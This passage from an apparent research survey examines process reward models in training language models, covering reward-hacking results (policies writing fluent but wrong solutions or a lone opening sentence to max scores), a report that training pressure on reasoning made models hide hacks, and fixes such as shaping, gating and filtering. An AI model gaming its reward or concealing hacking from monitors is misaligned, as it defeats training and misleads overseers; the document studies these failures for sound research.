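Tiwari and colleagues next used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the other used the Qwen PRM.

Under the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4 percent, about one of the thirty problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. This PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so a score of 0.8 for such answers is far too high.

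Under the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which is another case of the lone opening step. The score is defensible by the PRM's own standard because the sentence contains no error. A PRM that located errors perfectly would have the same weakness, because it would still reward the absence of errors when the aim is a solution.

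Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The Qwen PRM resisted this search best, although the policy trained on its rewards collapsed more completely.

### How much of the higher score was style?

A rising score with flat accuracy could mean that the policy learned better mathematics that still fell short of the answer, or that it learned a manner of writing. To separate the two, Tiwari and colleagues took the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM were:

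| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43 percent, of that gain. So at least this much of the gain seems to have come from wording that the PRM scores too highly.

The other 57 percent remained after rewording, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to content. But almost none of the answers to the training problems were correct, so instead of learning to reason better, the policy may just as well have learned to include the kinds of steps that appear in good solutions, without getting them right.

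In the editing test, rephrasing an ordinary solution lowered its score from the larger Skywork PRM by 0.02. Here, rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered their score by 0.169, about eight times as much. Style can thus seem to have little effect on a PRM's scores for a fixed set of solutions, even if the PRM rewards a particular style once a policy has found it. But the two measurements come from PRMs of different sizes, and part of the 0.169 drop could have occurred because the rewording made the solutions worse. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the same PRM would have resolved both uncertainties.

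### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their own editing test contradicts the idea that PRMs respond only to fluency. The test edited only the question, so the solution had the wrong numbers but was as fluent as before, and the Qwen PRM lowered its score by 0.85 on average. The description fits the small Skywork PRM better, but even for that model, more than half of the gain remained after rewording.

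The training runs were also close to a worst case. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solves AIME problems. If it succeeds 3 percent of the time, about 78 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so any scorer has very little good reasoning to reinforce. The easiest way for the policy to raise its score is then to change its writing rather than its reasoning. The runs also lacked an outcome reward, which would not have rewarded the empty sentence.

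PRMs have done better on problems within the policy's reach. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policies improved by 7 to 10 points on mathematics benchmarks when trained with step scores alone, before they began to hack the reward. A PRM that only detected fluent prose could not easily have produced that gain. The evidence better fits the view that PRMs recognise many local errors in the kinds of text they were trained on. This ability probably breaks down on the text a policy produces when trained to raise PRM scores, in ways that differ from one PRM to another.

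### Drift in the training of an agent

Agents show the same divergence, even when the step scores come from the results of their own actions. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent can take at most 30 actions per game. The PRM, another model of the same size, learned to predict the average return of trajectories that took a given action in a given state. Its labels were therefore based on actual game outcomes, with no judge involved.

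With a PRM trained on 10,000 trajectories, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82 to 70 percent, while the PRM's scores on validation data kept rising throughout. The success rate fell even though training penalised the policy for moving away from the one that had generated the PRM's data.

The decline did not show in the PRM's scores. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy started exploiting one of them, but all their scores rose together. This was probably because the PRMs shared a training method and a source of trajectories, and so had the same blind spots. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different strengths, which may work better, but they did not test this in training.

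A stronger scorer does not remove the problem either. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, the video-editing agent that wasted turns gathering evidence got its process rewards from Gemini 3.8 Flash, with three verdicts averaged for each turn. The trainer compared each turn only with the same turn in other attempts and did not add up process rewards from later turns, so the agent could not gain by taking more turns to build up a larger total. It still learned to make redundant tool calls that the judge scored well. Even so, on the longest tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns, the final score was higher with these rewards (0.239) than with outcome rewards alone (0.201).

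### Should the PRM change during training?

If drift causes the failure, one remedy is to keep the PRM's training data up to date. In each of several rounds, Choudhury had the current policy play 10,000 games, trained a PRM on the results, and then trained the policy against that PRM, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that had played the games. The success rate on unseen games rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and finally 88.1 percent. Success levelled off within each round and rose again with a new PRM. Choudhury attributes the levelling off to the policy exploiting the PRM outside its training data.

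This is good evidence that a fixed PRM eventually stops being useful, but weaker evidence of how much updating the PRM helps. Later rounds also had more training steps and PRMs trained on more successful play, and Choudhury reports no run that kept the first PRM for the same total number of steps. The last gain was small, possibly because the model had reached its capacity.

Updating the reward model also helps only if the new labels penalize the exploit. In ALFWorld they do, because a useless action that leads to failure lowers the average return of the trajectories containing it. Monte Carlo labels for mathematics would not penalize the empty opening sentence. A completer that continues from "let's solve this problem step by step" succeeds about as often as it does from the bare question, so under the hard rule the sentence gets the label 1 on every problem that at least one continuation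 solves. Retraining on these labels would reinforce the high score for the sentence. The trainer has to give a low score to answers that stop without a result, however good their steps are.

A policy may also switch to another exploit when an update closes the one it was using. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested this with a flawed scorer that was not a PRM and had three known families of exploits. The researchers took copies of a policy that was already hacking the scorer and trained them further under changed rewards. When they blocked two of the families, the hacking concentrated on the third. Training another copy on a correct reward suppressed the hacking but did not remove what the policy had learned. The rate of hacking fell to 0.03 after 80 steps, but when the researchers restored the flawed scorer, it climbed to 0.25 in 22 steps. The original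 policy had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

If PRMs behave similarly, updating them works best before an exploit becomes established, and a trainer who finds one late should return to an earlier checkpoint instead of only repairing the scorer. A fixed PRM is still reasonable for short runs if someone regularly measures real success, the only signal that revealed the decline in Choudhury's experiment. For longer runs, an updated PRM looks better when new outcomes are easy to collect, as in a game that reports success automatically. With human step labels, each update requires new annotation, and even automatic retraining adds the resource demands and complexity that DeepSeek-AI objected to.

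### Training on written reasoning

Feedback on reasoning can also change what a policy writes without improving what it does. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that also put training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

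## Can a checked final result keep step rewards honest?

In the reward hacking cases described so far, step scores rose while the policy got no better at its task. Many proposed fixes therefore tie step scores to a result that a program can check, such as a final answer or the state of a phone after a task.

### Step rewards that cancel out

The oldest of these repairs comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studied which extra rewards leave the best policy for a task unchanged. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how extra rewards can change the best policy, using the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If every move towards the goal earns 3 extra points, it gains 2 in total, while a move back still loses only 1. Riding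 back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

*Potential-based shaping* fixes this by taking back on the return trip whatever it paid on the way out. Every state $s$ gets a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory through the states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

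$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If finished trajectories always have a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. For a language model, $s_0$ is the prompt, so every answer to that prompt loses the same amount. The ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the best policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

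Suppose there is no discount and a PRM supplies the potentials. It scores the prompt 0.5 and the next three states 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. The finished answer has a potential of 0. The last two columns give the return from each step onward after adding an outcome reward of 1 or 0.

| Step | Score before | Score after | Extra reward | Return if correct | Return if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
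| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The extra rewards sum to −0.5, whatever the intermediate scores are. If a trainer leaves out the last term, −0.9, the sum becomes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The total then rises with the PRM's last score, so the policy earns more reward by ending on text that the PRM overrates. The Delta rule of Gao and colleagues has a similar problem with the first step, because its sum reduces to that step's score and the policy chooses the step.

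### The price of the guarantee

In the table, the return from each step is the outcome reward minus the score of the state in which the step began, so the potential works as a baseline. Success from a state that the PRM scored 0.2 earns more credit than success from one it scored 0.9, which can make training less noisy. But a high PRM score for a step gives the policy no lasting incentive to take it. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$ under any policy, not only the best one. A correct answer reached by luck gets the same total reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

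Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting those values from the potential. A good potential can therefore speed up learning without changing its goal.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and real training stops long before reaching it. Common adjustments to the rewards can also break the guarantee. For example, two wrong answers to the same prompt might have 4 and 16 steps, with extra rewards that sum to −0.5 for each answer. The mean over all 20 steps is −0.05. Subtracting that mean from every step, as the process-supervised version of GRPO does, changes the sums to −0.3 and +0.3, so the longer answer looks better. Clipping can also change the sum. If no step in the table could lose more than 0.5, the sum would be −0.1 instead of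 −0.5.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two later methods related to potential-based shaping to PRMs and proved that both preserve the best policy. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts an answer's average step score from the score of each step, so every answer's process rewards sum to 0. ADOPS raises the process rewards of correct answers whose sum is below the best one, and lowers those of wrong answers whose total would otherwise reach that of a correct answer.

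They checked this on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, where each line is labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the solution with the highest total of process and outcome reward. The table gives shares of all solutions.

| Process reward | Correct, but below the highest total | Wrong, but with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 44.8% | 3.2% |
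| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 44.8 percent includes correct solutions that lost only to longer correct ones. Correct solutions almost never lost under Delta, so most of Delta's 13.5 percent probably comes from questions with no correct solution in the dataset.

Forbes and colleagues report no training run, and GRM may behave differently in one. Suppose the first step of a two-step answer scores 0.5 and the second scores either 0.9 or 0.1. GRM turns these scores into −0.2 and +0.2 if the second step scores 0.9, and into +0.2 and −0.2 if it scores 0.1. Both pairs sum to 0. But trainers usually credit each step only with the rewards from that step onward, so the second step gets +0.2 or −0.2 depending on the PRM's score, and the policy can exploit this. Crediting every step with the full total would prevent that, but it would also remove all step-level information.

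### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* keeps the step scores as they are but uses them only when every sampled answer is wrong. It samples eight answers to each prompt and checks their results. If some are correct and some are wrong, it runs ordinary GRPO on the outcomes. If all are correct, it does nothing. If all are wrong, it uses the PRM, adding up the step scores from each step onward and normalising these sums across the group.

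Groups without a correct answer are common. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct answer for 45.6 percent of MATH prompts before training and 39.9 percent after one pass of GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH dataset, the figures were 82.9 and 78.2 percent.

The published results for this model give the following averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
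| Outcome only | 24.8% |
| One PRM score per answer | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per answer, with the gate | 26.7% |
| Step scores, without the gate | 21.7% |
| Step scores, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate clearly matters, and it matters more than using separate step scores. The gain over outcome rewards is small, at 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's abstract reports gains of about 20 and 12 percent, but these are averages of relative improvements. The larger model's rise from 6.67 to 10 percent on AIME 2024, one more problem out of thirty, counts as a relative gain of 50 percent. A modified GRPO without any PRM reached 26.6 percent at the smaller size.

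The gate also lets the PRM's scores determine the advantages whenever a group has no correct answer to check them against, which is the case for most prompts on a hard dataset. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all the summed scores in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't protect against an exploit that appears in only some of the eight answers, because those answers still rank above the rest. Summing step scores also still favours answers padded with extra steps. Both problems end once at least one answer in the group is correct.

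In one comparison, the policy trained on one PRM score per answer received an average score of 0.51 from the PRM used in training but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs, so it had adapted less to the quirks of the PRM it was trained with. However, its accuracy was no higher, and fewer than 2 percent of answers in the comparison were correct.

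### Using the PRM only to choose examples

A PRM has less influence still if it only selects the answers that enter an update. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their version of this PROF. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers and check their results.
2. Average the step scores of each answer, subtracting a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
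3. Keep a fixed number of answers, split as evenly as possible between correct and wrong.
4. Among the correct answers, keep those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, keep those with the lowest averages or choose at random.
5. Run GRPO on the remaining answers with outcome rewards alone.

Suppose five of eight answers are correct, with average scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the trainer keeps four answers. It keeps the correct answers that scored 0.9 and 0.8, along with two wrong ones. A wrong answer can never get a positive advantage, however high the PRM scores it.

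Ye and colleagues compared the filter with a blended reward that adds the average step score, multiplied by a weight, to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Outcome only | Blended reward | Filter correct answers only | Filter both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
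| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Blending did worse than using no PRM at all, and the policy's answers became long and repetitive. Merely including a checked outcome in the reward is evidently not enough, which fits the later failures of Cheng and colleagues' mix of step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems. (Liu and colleagues combine the two signals only after turning each into an advantage.)

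Filtering the correct answers helped all three policies. It also worked with a weak PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model that Tiwari and colleagues' policy had hacked thoroughly. Filtering with that model still raised the larger Qwen policy's score to 51.0. The method samples more answers than it trains on, so each update takes more computation. When compared at equal computation, it still led by almost two points.

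The filter is supposed to remove correct answers with bad reasoning, but it does so imperfectly. In 2,000 samples from the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3 percent of the correct answers. Dropping the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones, while dropping a random half would remove 50 percent. By these figures, about 18 percent of the remaining answers were still flawed. After training, the flawed share of correct test answers was 8 percent with outcome rewards and 6 percent with the filter. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also discard valid solutions because the PRM gives their style low scores, a loss that these figures don't measure.

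### Milestones from successful attempts

Step rewards can come from an agent's own successful attempts. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate Android phones. When an attempt passes the automatic check for its task, GPT-4o condenses it into a short list of milestones, such as clicking the search button. GPT-4o revises the list if a later successful attempt takes a better route.

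During training, a small text-comparison model scores the similarity between each action's description and the next milestone on the list. A score above 0.75 counts as a match. In a successful attempt, only matching steps earn a milestone reward, so detours earn nothing extra. In a failed attempt that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step earns $k/K$, and a matching step also earns half its similarity score. The trainer multiplies all milestone rewards by 0.3 at first, and by slightly less with each pass through the data.

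If a failed attempt reaches two of four milestones, an ordinary step earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A step that matches a milestone with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Even a failure that reaches every milestone earns at most 0.45 per step, while every step of a success earns at least 1. This ordering holds only if each milestone counts once. In the published pseudocode, the last milestone stays active after a match, so an agent could get credit for it repeatedly.

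The table gives success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. In the third row, GPT-4o judged whether each step was helpful.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Judge's step scores | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The abstract reports a gain of more than 10 points over the untrained agents. The gain over agents trained with outcome rewards alone is 4.3 points at both sizes. The larger agent solved four of the 21 hard tasks (19.0 percent) with milestones and two (9.5 percent) with outcome rewards.

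The matching is also rough, as the similarity threshold was right on only 81.3 percent of 500 human-labelled pairs. It compares descriptions without inspecting the phone, so it can credit an action that had no effect. The method gives no milestone guidance on a task until the agent has succeeded at it once, which had happened for 83.8 percent of tasks after 100 epochs and 92.7 percent by the end of training.

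### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

All these repairs assume that a correct result deserves a reward. Ye and colleagues express the problem with this in a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy reasons soundly and $\epsilon$ the probability that unsound reasoning still gives the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the expected outcome reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \alpha + \epsilon(1 - \alpha)$$

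With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the expected reward is 0.525. If the policy learns to guess or recall answers so well that $\epsilon$ rises to 0.5, the expected reward rises to 0.75 even though its reasoning has not improved.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many such answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. Four annotators examined its solutions to 170 problems from four benchmarks and sorted the unsound ones by how they had reached the right answer:

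| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing three cases and declaring a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumping from confused work to the correct value | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral | 18 |
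| Irrelevant error | A wrong sign when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These types differ in severity. Many teachers would let an unstated precondition pass, whereas a miracle step leaves out the solution.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely replies. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other types of unsound solution. The researchers suggest that the answers come partly from memorization during the model's earlier training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. Two stronger models also gave unsound solutions. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had reached the correct answer only through unsound solutions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 came with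 unsound solutions.

They replaced the outcome reward with a score for the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to apply it to whole solutions. With this reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the correct answer through sound reasoning rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. The version published at the ACL conference, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026), repeats both results.

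Gemini judged soundness in these comparisons, and the human checks suggest a smaller effect. People rated 152 of 403 correct answers (38 percent) as unsound after outcome training, and 153 of 457 (33 percent) after training with marking schemes. Training with marking schemes thus produced more sound correct answers, but about as many unsound ones. The 71 percent figure also leaves out every answer that Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme, so it excludes any miracle steps the scheme missed.

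Gemini caught 295 of the 304 unsound answers in the human sample, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones. It was about equally strict with both policies, so its strictness does not explain the difference between them. The small scoring model was less dependable, as 17.6 percent of the solutions it gave ten points were unsound.

### When no result can be checked

Without a verified outcome, potential-based shaping has no original goal to preserve, PROF cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones, and VeriGate would treat every prompt as unsolved and rely on the PRM throughout. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether milestones could replace the success check.

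Marking schemes come closest to replacing a final-answer check, since they gave a usable reward without one during training. But Mang and colleagues relied on known answers earlier, when they discarded every problem on which Gemini's solution disagreed with the reference. For an essay or a research plan, a trainer would have to accept the marking scheme on trust or have experts examine it. The scoring model also stayed fixed while the policy changed, and the run lasted only 200 steps. Other PRM-based runs seemed stable for longer than that before they collapsed.

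## Why can finer-grained rewards make training noisier?

Step rewards can make training noisier even if they are unbiased and the policy never exploits them. Their errors make the advantages vary at random, so individual updates often point the wrong way and training needs more samples. Researchers usually recommend frequent rewards to reduce noise, because with a single score at the end, the credit for each step depends on chance in all the other steps. Step rewards remove that source of noise but add errors of their own, so they can either reduce or increase the total noise.

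### The noise that accurate step rewards remove

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a text-only task with a final reward of 1 or 0, a step's advantage is the change it makes in the policy's chance of success. Suppose the chance is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 1 after the third, which gives the correct answer. The advantages are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, which add up to 0.5, the outcome minus the initial chance. Outcome-only training would give all three steps +0.5, even though the second lowered the chance of success.

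We can calculate the size of this noise from the same identity. True advantages average zero in every state, so they are uncorrelated across steps and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the outcome's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With ten steps, each step contributes 0.025 on average. Outcome-only training gives each step an advantage with the full variance of 0.25, so on average nine-tenths of that variance comes from chance at the other nine steps.

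Suppose a scorer estimates each step's advantage with an independent error of variance $v$. The estimate has a variance of $0.025 + v$, which is below the 0.25 of outcome-only training as long as $v$ is below 0.225, or a standard deviation of about 0.47. Even a crude scorer therefore reduces the noise if the trainer uses each score on its own. If the trainer instead adds up the scores from each step to the end, the first step's total includes ten errors and the luck of nine later steps. Its variance is $0.25 + 10v$, which is higher than under outcome-only training.

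### How much can outcomes alone teach?

Perhaps step rewards are worth some noise because outcomes contain too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions they contain nearly as much. Their starting point is a fixed set of $n$ trajectories from an old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, each with only its total reward. They fit a step reward function $\hat r$ to these totals by least squares and pass it to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted function predicts the value of any policy $\pi$ with an error of at most

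$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected total under the fitted rewards, $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the old policy does. Algorithms that receive true step rewards also need data in proportion to $C$, so outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$.

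The result is surprising because errors within a trajectory can cancel. A fitted function might overrate the first half of a trajectory by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, and the total would still be right. But if other trajectories reach the same middle state by a correctly rated route, their totals will be off by 0.3, so fitting will correct the error. The proof relies on trajectories sharing states in this way.

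In language models, different sequences of actions rarely lead to the same state. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new one always takes the first. If the state at each step is the same whatever the policy did before, $C$ is 2. If the state is the whole text so far, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the ratio at the last step is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training. The comparison still holds formally, since step rewards need the same coverage, but both kinds of supervision may then need exponentially more data as length grows.

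The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that all the data exists before training begins. Reinforcement learning gathers new trajectories after every update, and whether the result extends to that case is an open question. The theorem also doesn't bound the noise in a method like GRPO, which never fits a reward function to the totals. It weakens the claim that outcome labels inherently contain too little information to learn from, but a given algorithm may still learn poorly from them.

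Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each action with its advantage under some fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding it with the expected return, which in a pass-or-fail task is the chance of success, can change the best policy. They construct a task in which the policy that maximises these rewards scores at least a third of a point below the optimum, where total rewards range from 0 to 1. Scores from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimate this same chance of success.

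### PRIME: a reward for every token

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) took token-level rewards furthest. Its method, PRIME, rewards each token with the log-ratio $r_t = \beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reward model $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ both start as copies of the policy, so all rewards are zero at first. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and a program checks whether they are correct. The trainer adds up each answer's token rewards and converts the sum into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. It then adjusts $\pi_\phi$ to bring this prediction closer to the program's result. For example, a correct answer with a sum of 0.4 has a predicted probability of about 60 percent, and training raises it.

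The advantage of token $t$ in an answer of $L$ tokens combines both kinds of reward:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{L} (r_k - b) + (R - \bar R)$$

The baseline $b$ is the average token reward in the other answers to the prompt, $R$ is the answer's outcome reward, and $\bar R$ is the other answers' average outcome reward. Suppose three tokens remain, with rewards of 0.07, −0.02 and 0.01, and $b$ is 0.01. The process part is 0.06 − 0.03 + 0 = 0.03. If this answer and one of the other three are correct, the outcome part is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

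The table compares PRIME with the same algorithm using only outcome rewards. The policy has 7 billion parameters, and the last two benchmark rows test programming.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome only, 240 steps | PRIME, 240 steps | PRIME, 592 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
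| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |

The 15.1-point gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between the last column and the first. At 240 steps, the paper reports averages of 36.9 for outcome rewards and 41.0 for PRIME. But the seven outcome-only scores average 38.1, so unless one of them is a misprint, the gain is 2.9 points, not 4.1. With three other reinforcement-learning algorithms, adding the token rewards raised the average by 1.7 to 3.6 points. PRIME also reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40 percent as many steps, and although each step took about 28 percent longer, PRIME needed roughly half the time.

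PRIME's token rewards add up to the reward model's score for the answer, which varies between answers to the same prompt. Potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore does not apply to PRIME, although Cui and colleagues suggest that PRIME is a form of such shaping.

### How token errors add up

The outcome labels in PRIME constrain only the sum of an answer's token rewards. A sum of 0.4 could come from one token worth 0.4 or from 400 tokens worth 0.001 each. The split among tokens depends on what the reward model has generalised from other answers, and errors are likely. Zhang therefore treats probability ratios like these token rewards as proxies for a token's contribution until someone calibrates them against real continuations.

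Suppose that each token's reward has an error with variance $s^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $r$. The sum of $L$ errors contains $L$ variances and $L(L-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$L s^2 + L(L-1)\,r s^2 = L s^2\big(1 + (L-1)r\big)$$

Taking the average instead of the sum divides this by $L^2$:

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{L}\right)$$

The table gives both variances as multiples of $s^2$.

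| Tokens | Average, r = 0 | Average, r = 0.2 | Sum, r = 0 | Sum, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 100 | 2,080 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 | 1,000 | 200,800 |

Averaging 100 independent errors removes 99 percent of their variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes only 79 percent, and adding more tokens can't bring the variance below $0.2s^2$. Correlation is likely because the same model scores every token. For example, if it overrates a certain style, it will overrate a whole passage written in that style.

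Summing fine-grained rewards makes their errors grow. PRIME adds up the rewards of all remaining tokens, so the noise is greatest at the start of an answer, when the most tokens are left. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, also warns that adding up imperfect process rewards amplifies estimation errors.

On the scale of the first example, a scorer's error might have a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). If it scores ten steps and the trainer adds up the scores, the errors contribute a variance of 0.1. If it scores 1,000 tokens with the same error each, they contribute 10, which is forty times the variance of the outcome. To add no more noise than the step scorer, a token scorer would need an error variance 100 times smaller. Real token errors may well be smaller than step errors, but their variance has to shrink in proportion to the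 number of tokens, and faster if the errors are correlated.

Finer-grained rewards make training noisier here only because the trainer adds the token scores together. If it used each score on its own, each advantage would contain a single error with a variance of 0.01, and the advantages would vary less than under outcome-only training. Most of that variation would still be error, because a token in a 1,000-token answer accounts for only 0.00025 of the outcome's variance on average.

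### What averaging gives up

Giving every token in a step the average of their rewards reduces noise, but it also hides differences between them. Suppose each of 100 tokens has a true reward of 0.1, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average true reward is 0.1 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the reward is twice the typical error instead of a fifth of it. But if one token has a true reward of −1 and the other 99 have 0, the average is −0.01, which is only a fifth of the typical error. The bad token would have been easier to detect if it were scored separately, because its reward of −1 is twice the standard deviation of 0.5.

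Mistakes in mathematics often look like the second case. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model should write 24 × 300 for 24 maple trees at $300 each but writes 600 × 300. The line goes wrong at the first digit, where the model was also uncertain. Similarly, an agent may write long reasoning and then a short command that decides what happens. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) points out that when all tokens get equal credit, the reasoning tokens dominate the update because there are far more of them.

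### iStar: one reward per turn

Liu and colleagues' remedy for noisy token rewards, iStar, calculates one implicit reward for each turn of an agent:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and a program or judge scores the results.
2. The trainer pairs better attempts with worse ones and trains a reward model $\pi_\phi$ to prefer the better one in each pair.
3. The reward model scores each turn, including both the reasoning and the action.
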